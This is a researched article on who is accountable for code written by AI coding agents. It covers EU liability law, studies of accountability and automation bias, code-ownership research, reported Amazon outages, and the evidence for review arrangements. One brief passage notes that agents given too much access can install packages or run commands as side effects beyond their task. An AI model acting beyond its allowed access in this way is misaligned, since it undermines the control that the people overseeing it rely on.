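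Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, property damage and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. It would cover a house fire started by a faulty heating controller, but not the online shop's lost sales. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable. It is less clear whether the provider of a coding agent could be liable as the maker of a defective component when a customer ships the agent's code.

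Records matter more under the new rules. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. Claims can generally arise for up to ten years after the product goes on the market, long after an audit log that keeps approvals for 180 days has deleted them.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements that apply before anyone suffers damage. It covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess security risks, take care when using third-party components and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

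Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The company needs somebody who can quickly find out how the code works, although the law doesn't require the person who approved it to remember.

### A firm's liability and an engineer's accountability

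These laws and contracts mostly bind firms. The "user" in the terms of service is usually an organisation, as Farrag and Saber note, and the EU laws put their main duties on the manufacturer. An employed engineer is normally neither the user nor the manufacturer. If the engineer makes a mistake at work, the employer usually has to deal with outside claims. The engineer answers to the employer, perhaps in an incident review or a disciplinary hearing, and employment law limits what the employer can do.

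Either kind of accountability can exist without the other. The postcode failure might not give anyone a claim under the Product Liability Directive, yet the engineer could still have to explain the approval to a manager. The maker of the heating controller could be liable for the fire even if every engineer had worked carefully, so a court's finding against the firm doesn't show that an engineer did anything wrong. This separation doesn't exist for a freelancer who sells an app under their own name, and the provider's indemnity clause may apply to them personally.

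A firm's duty to check an agent's output also doesn't determine which employee must do the checking. The firm decides that when it assigns work and sets approval rules, and those decisions can easily create a crumple zone. The EU's AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk systems by requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Farrag and Saber point out that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk, so firms that use them generally have no such obligation. An engineer who lacks the authority to refuse a merge can still explain what happened, but the manager who set those conditions has more to justify.

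## Which accountability arrangements the evidence supports

A manager who lets agents write most of the code still has to decide who is accountable for it. Teams can name an owner for each module or a sponsor for each agent pull request. They can also require approval from an expert or a senior engineer, make the whole team responsible, label AI-written code, write instructions for agents, or review incidents without blame. Some developers prefer to rely on automated tests rather than on people reading the code.

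Most of these arrangements depend on people checking more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. Psychologists tested for this effect long before coding agents existed and found that it occurs only under some conditions.

### Experiments on accountability

Suppose a reviewer approves an agent's postcode check. Under process accountability, the reviewer has to explain how they reviewed it, whereas under outcome accountability they are judged only on whether orders later fail.

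Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite that review for the finding that experiments tend to favour process accountability. People who expected to explain their methods were less likely to keep investing in a failing project, judged probabilities more accurately and searched for information more thoroughly. One proposed reason is that they felt safe as long as they could defend their method, so stress interfered less with their thinking. Another is that people don't learn how to be accurate just from being asked for accuracy.

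The advantage may not extend to code review. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found the advantage on simple tasks but not on complex ones, where people must consider several clues together. Code review is usually closer to the complex tasks, because whether a line is safe often depends on code elsewhere.

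Patil and colleagues also doubt that the experiments apply to real organisations. Participants who had to explain their method usually didn't know which methods the evaluator would approve of, so they had to think about what they could defend. Employees often do know, and can follow an accepted procedure even when it works badly. *Do the Right Thing* gives this concern some support. In a simulated meeting with advertising professionals, accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A compulsory "I have reviewed this" box therefore poorly reproduces the process accountability tested in the laboratory. Asking reviewers to explain in their own words why a change is safe would be closer to it.

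#### Relying on automation

Aviation researchers have studied a problem that resembles approving an agent's work without reading it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

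The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. They still responded correctly to more events overall than students without it (88.67 compared with 83.68).

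In a related experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer such errors and relied less uncritically on the aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both are closer to outcome accountability, so requiring people to explain their method isn't the only approach that can work. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* covers experiments in which both students and commercial pilots who considered themselves accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

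Telling professionals that they are accountable may not be enough, however. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told pilots they were accountable, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable did perform better, but the researchers found this in an analysis they ran afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

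The flight task is only loosely similar to code review. A student could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that never failed, whereas a reviewer may need an hour and has no instrument that is always right, which probably makes skipping the check more tempting. But the students had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge while they steered, and a reviewer can usually set aside time to read. Reviewers also answer to colleagues they will see again, not to an experimenter. The experiments are good evidence that people accept automated advice they could easily have checked, but they don't show how many faults an accountability rule would prevent in software.

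### Naming one person

A named module owner, listed in the code-owner file, should know about each change and be able to explain the module after a failure. Support comes mainly from older ownership studies. Greiler and colleagues, for example, found that Microsoft files without a majority owner had about six times as many bugs. In that study, though, the owner was whoever had made most of the changes, rather than someone a manager had chosen. The study also didn't involve agents or test whether assigning owners reduces bugs.

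Zabardast and colleagues' study is more relevant because it covered official owners. Components built up technical debt faster when the team that officially owned them was not the main contributor. If an agent writes most of a module, the official owner isn't the main contributor even at the start, and adding a name to the code-owner file doesn't change that.

People may also avoid roles that make them accountable for code. *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability* (Bartsch, Lother and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 developers of open-source AI software. A stronger sense of accountability went with higher code quality, as far as the developers could judge, but it also discouraged them from taking part. Interviews can't establish how strong either effect is, but discouraging participation could matter a great deal to projects that depend on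 volunteers.

A sponsor answers for a single pull request instead of a whole module. The sponsor is usually the person who assigned the task or ran the agent, so the team doesn't have to look for one. The Linux kernel uses this kind of arrangement, requiring the submitter to review and sign off on AI-generated code.

None of the studies here compared projects with and without sponsors. Participants in Seo and colleagues' experiment were willing to accept accountability even for code written entirely by the AI, but the pilots' results suggest that assigning responsibility doesn't reliably make people check more.

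A sponsor can't replace a second reviewer, who might notice that the sponsor had misunderstood the task. A quota of approvals could also turn the sponsor into a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures they had little control over. A team could ask each sponsor to write two or three sentences on what they checked and what they left to the tests. This would give a later investigator more information than an approval does, although a sponsor in a hurry could have an agent write the sentences.

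### Requiring someone else's approval

GitHub can block a merge until a code owner approves it, which lets a team require review by someone who knows the module. Bird and colleagues similarly advise reviewing minor contributors' changes more closely. The best direct evidence probably comes from studies of review ownership and reviewers' expertise, which found more defects where contributors or reviewers had little experience of the code. However, Krutauz and colleagues later got inconsistent results for review measures in general. These studies compared existing modules of human-written code, and none tested what happens when a project starts to require expert approval.

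Experts may find agents' work harder to judge than a colleague's. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues point out that reviewers can learn the strengths and weaknesses of a human author, while a language model's competence is uneven and partly random. A reviewer who knows that a colleague often forgets time zones can look for that mistake first, but has less idea where to look in an agent's work.

Requiring an expert to approve every change to a module is also hard to sustain when agents change a lot of code. An expert who reviews for two hours a day at 200 lines an hour can read 400 lines a day. If agents change 4,000 lines of the module a day, either changes wait in a long queue or the expert approves them without reading them. The team can reserve expert approval for the riskiest changes, but then somebody has to decide which those are. And if an agent wrote the module and nobody studied it,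 there may be no expert to ask.

#### Senior sign-off and the Amazon outages

Senior sign-off is easier to organise than expert approval, because a team always knows who its senior engineers are, but it is weaker if those engineers don't know the module. In Rahman and Devanbu's study of code authors, general experience in the project made no difference to defects, which is a reason to doubt that seniority alone makes someone a good approver.

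Press reports in March 2026 made Amazon the best-known example of this policy, although Amazon denies having adopted it. According to NDTV, which relayed a Business Insider report on internal documents, a disruption to Amazon's shopping site on 2 March led to about 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the causes. An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders.

*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on what followed. Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president responsible for the site, reportedly wrote in an email that he planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to have their AI-assisted changes signed off by more senior engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement.

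In a blog post, Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its claims.

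Other reports on the internal documents fit this account less well. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) relays the Financial Times's finding that a document for the meeting about the outages had originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV also describes a 90-day programme for about 335 critical systems, under which engineers had to have two people review their work before any change and use a formal documentation and approval tool.

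The programme and Amazon's denial can both be accurate if the two-reviewer rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. The senior sign-off rule remains disputed, so the Amazon case isn't good evidence that a large company adopted it or that it works. The reports also include no figures on whether outages fell during the 90 days.

Another required signature might not have prevented the larger outage. According to the internal documents, the outage followed a change that someone had deployed without following the formal documentation and approval process, so enforcing that process would have been the more direct remedy. In the wiki incident, a senior engineer who knew the page was out of date might have noticed the bad advice, but a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied.

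Requiring sign-off only for junior staff could also cause resentment. Patil and colleagues cite research in which people reacted badly to controls that portrayed them as lazy or incompetent. Requiring sign-off for all changes to critical systems avoids singling anyone out, but it needs more reviewers.

### Sharing responsibility across the team

Some teams make everyone answerable for all the code. This suits software that many people change, and it avoids depending on one person who may be away. *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) is the best study of how colleagues come to share responsibility. The researchers interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for code quality, then ran four focus groups of five or six people. Each group spent an hour on reviews by colleagues and another on reviews by ChatGPT.

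In the interviews, engineers mostly described accountability as personal, based on their standards, integrity, pride and reputation. In the peer reviews, they described the author and reviewers as jointly accountable. One participant said that after approving a colleague's change, "I'm also on the line at that point". This shared responsibility broke down when a language model did the review, because participants couldn't hold it to account and it had no reputation to lose. One said that the author would then be the only person responsible.

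Many participants thought the model's feedback was good, and one suggested using it as a first check before a colleague's review. The study analysed what participants said, so it doesn't show that they wrote worse code or checked less carefully. The peer review always came before the model's review, so the order may explain some of the contrast. Participants were also judging early-2024 technology that couldn't see the rest of the code base, and people had written the code under review.

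In a follow-up study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, December 2025), 20 engineers submitted their own code, then discussed reviews of it from two or three people and from ChatGPT 4o. Fifteen took part in a second round with a prompt that matched their preferences. When a language model reviewed the code, accountability became individual and depended on the engineer's own motivation. But negative comments from a model were less upsetting than those from colleagues, and engineers seemed more willing to adopt them when they were clear and brief. A shy or defensive developer might learn more from such a review, even though nobody else shares responsibility for the result. Accountability was only one theme of the study, and the engineers had written the code themselves.

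Neither study tested the more extreme case in which one agent writes the code and another reviews it. If the findings carry over, the developer who merges the change will be the only person with anything at stake, and even that developer may not feel it strongly. The team can still declare joint responsibility, but most agent pull requests seem to involve only one person, so the others may not know the change exists. When responsibility is shared, everyone can easily assume that someone else checked the change.

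#### Blameless incident reviews

After a failure, many software teams hold a blameless review, in which they reconstruct what happened and why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. People still have to explain what they did, but the team promises not to punish them for what they disclose. A developer who merged an agent's change unread is more likely to admit it if the team will respond by improving its process rather than by disciplining the developer.

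Research on accountability gives this idea indirect support. Patil and colleagues point out that asking people to "justify/defend your views" conveys a different message from asking them to help the evaluator understand. Such wording changes can affect how people respond, though researchers haven't fully investigated their effect on decisions. This research didn't test incident reviews, and none of the studies here compared blameless reviews with other kinds, with or without agents.

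A blameless review can fail if nobody has to carry out its recommendations. It also needs a complete account of the incident. If the Financial Times's report about the deleted reference is right, people at Amazon's meeting had less reason to discuss whether AI-assisted changes were part of a pattern. When agents write the code, reviewers may also accept "the agent wrote it" as an explanation and stop too early. It is more useful to ask why the developer trusted the change, how many others they had to approve that day, and which test should have caught the fault.

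### Labels and written instructions

Reviewers and later investigators can see from a disclosure label that AI helped write a change. A team could use the labels to send those changes to a second reviewer. The best evidence from a large project comes from Linux, where so few contributors added the label that an investigator couldn't assume an unlabelled commit was written without AI. None of the studies here measured whether labels improve review or reduce defects.

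Labeling AI-generated code might remind reviewers to look more closely, or it might encourage overconfidence. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites eye-tracking research in which AI-generated code received less visual attention, perhaps because people were overconfident in it. Labels on code also don't cover cases where AI only gives advice, as Amazon says happened in its wiki incident.

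Written instructions record what a team expects of its agents, though they don't name anyone to hold accountable. A file might require every agent to run certain checks before it reports a change as complete. If an agent breaks that rule, the reviewer can point to an agreed standard, and the team can look up who added the rule if it turns out to be wrong.

This is the only arrangement here for which a study compared how projects fared after they adopted agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* used a difference-in-differences design and concentrated on projects where agents were the first AI coding tool. These included 182 with committed AI configuration, mostly instruction files, and 214 without. The researchers measured cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, and warnings from a tool that scans for likely problems:

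| Change after adopting agents | No committed configuration | Committed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Scanner warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated code | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose half as much in projects with these files, even though those projects added more code. The study's design provides much stronger evidence for the effect of adopting agents than for the effect of the files. Good engineering habits or more capable models could explain part of the difference between projects with and without the files.

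Timing is an even bigger problem, because the researchers sorted projects by the files they had in November 2025, at the end of the study period. Only 3.8% of the projects with files, or about seven, had committed one before the month they adopted agents. In the rest, the files can't have affected anything that happened before they were added. The researchers argue that the gap may be too small, because some teams probably wrote instructions in response to bad code. It could also be too large if teams whose adoption was going well were more likely to write them.

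The gap in complexity may be due to chance. On the study's logarithmic scale, complexity rose by 0.423 without files and 0.236 with them, a difference of 0.187. If the two estimates are independent, their published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.14 for this difference and a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.46. The two groups share some comparison projects, so the true interval is probably somewhat narrower. The gap in warnings is even less certain.

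The researchers call their findings hypothesis-generating, which seems right. Writing a short instruction file is still worth trying because it takes little effort, but teams have to maintain it. In the private company repositories the researchers also studied, developers never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after committing them. Amazon's wiki incident shows what can happen when an AI tool relies on outdated guidance.

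### Tests and limits instead of reading

Some developers do not think a person should have to read each change. They think people should decide what the software must do and must never do, then enforce those decisions automatically. Automated tests check behaviour, restricted permissions limit what an agent can access, and a staged release exposes a change to a few customers before the rest. A named person can still be accountable for these safeguards without being accountable for every line of code.

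There are some good reasons to rely less on line-by-line review. For a change as large as the Bun port, comparing the old and new programs' output is more realistic than reading every line. Tests also check the last change of the day as thoroughly as the first. Krutauz and colleagues' results suggest that human review is less effective than its reputation implies, although their data included little unreviewed code. Reading the changed lines also can't show everything an agent did. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues note that an agent with too much access can install packages or run commands as a side effect of its work.

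Amazon's explanations of its own failures also support technical limits. The company blamed the wiki incident on systems that let one engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have. The Stack reports that Amazon blamed a separate incident at AWS, its cloud business, on an engineer's overly broad permissions. But AWS's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, so it didn't rely on technical limits alone.

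The main objection is that somebody has to know what to test. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can repeat the mistake in its tests, so a developer has to write or carefully read at least the tests that define correct behaviour.

Reliable tests can also make people less watchful. The students with the flight aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students who had no aid. Developers who are used to seeing tests pass may likewise stop looking for problems that no test covers. They also learn less about the code, so they depend more on the agent when something unexpected fails.

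None of the studies here compared teams that read agent-written code with teams that only tested it. Relying on tests alone is easiest to defend for a port or a reversible change to an internal tool, where the team can reliably recognise a wrong result and undo the damage. It is much harder to defend for a new payment feature or security check. For those, a team can use tests to reduce how much code it reads, but still ask someone who knows the module to study the riskiest parts.

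### How the arrangements compare

The table sorts the arrangements by the kind of evidence behind them. "Untested" means only that none of the studies discussed here measured the arrangement's effect. Other researchers or companies may have measured it.

| Evidence | Arrangement | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with agents | Written instructions | Complexity rose about half as much in projects with committed files | Most files came after the agents, and the gap may be due to chance |
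| Older human studies | Named module owner | Code with a dominant author tended to have fewer defects | A named owner may not know agent-written code |
| Older human studies | Approval by someone who knows the module | Some studies linked reviewers' expertise to fewer defects | Experts are scarce, and later results were inconsistent |
| Older human studies | Shared team responsibility | In focus groups, peer review made responsibility collective | Review by a language model disrupted this |
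| Untested | Senior sign-off | None, and Amazon denies requiring it | Seniority is not knowledge of the module |
| Untested | Named sponsor for each agent pull request | Pilots who felt accountable checked automation more | Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect |
| Untested | Disclosure labels | Linux data measured use, not benefit | Most contributors seem to leave them out |
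| Untested | Blameless incident reviews | Indirect support from accountability research | The team may not act on the findings |
| Untested | Tests and limits instead of reading | The Bun port, a single case without a comparison | Tests can share the agent's misunderstanding |
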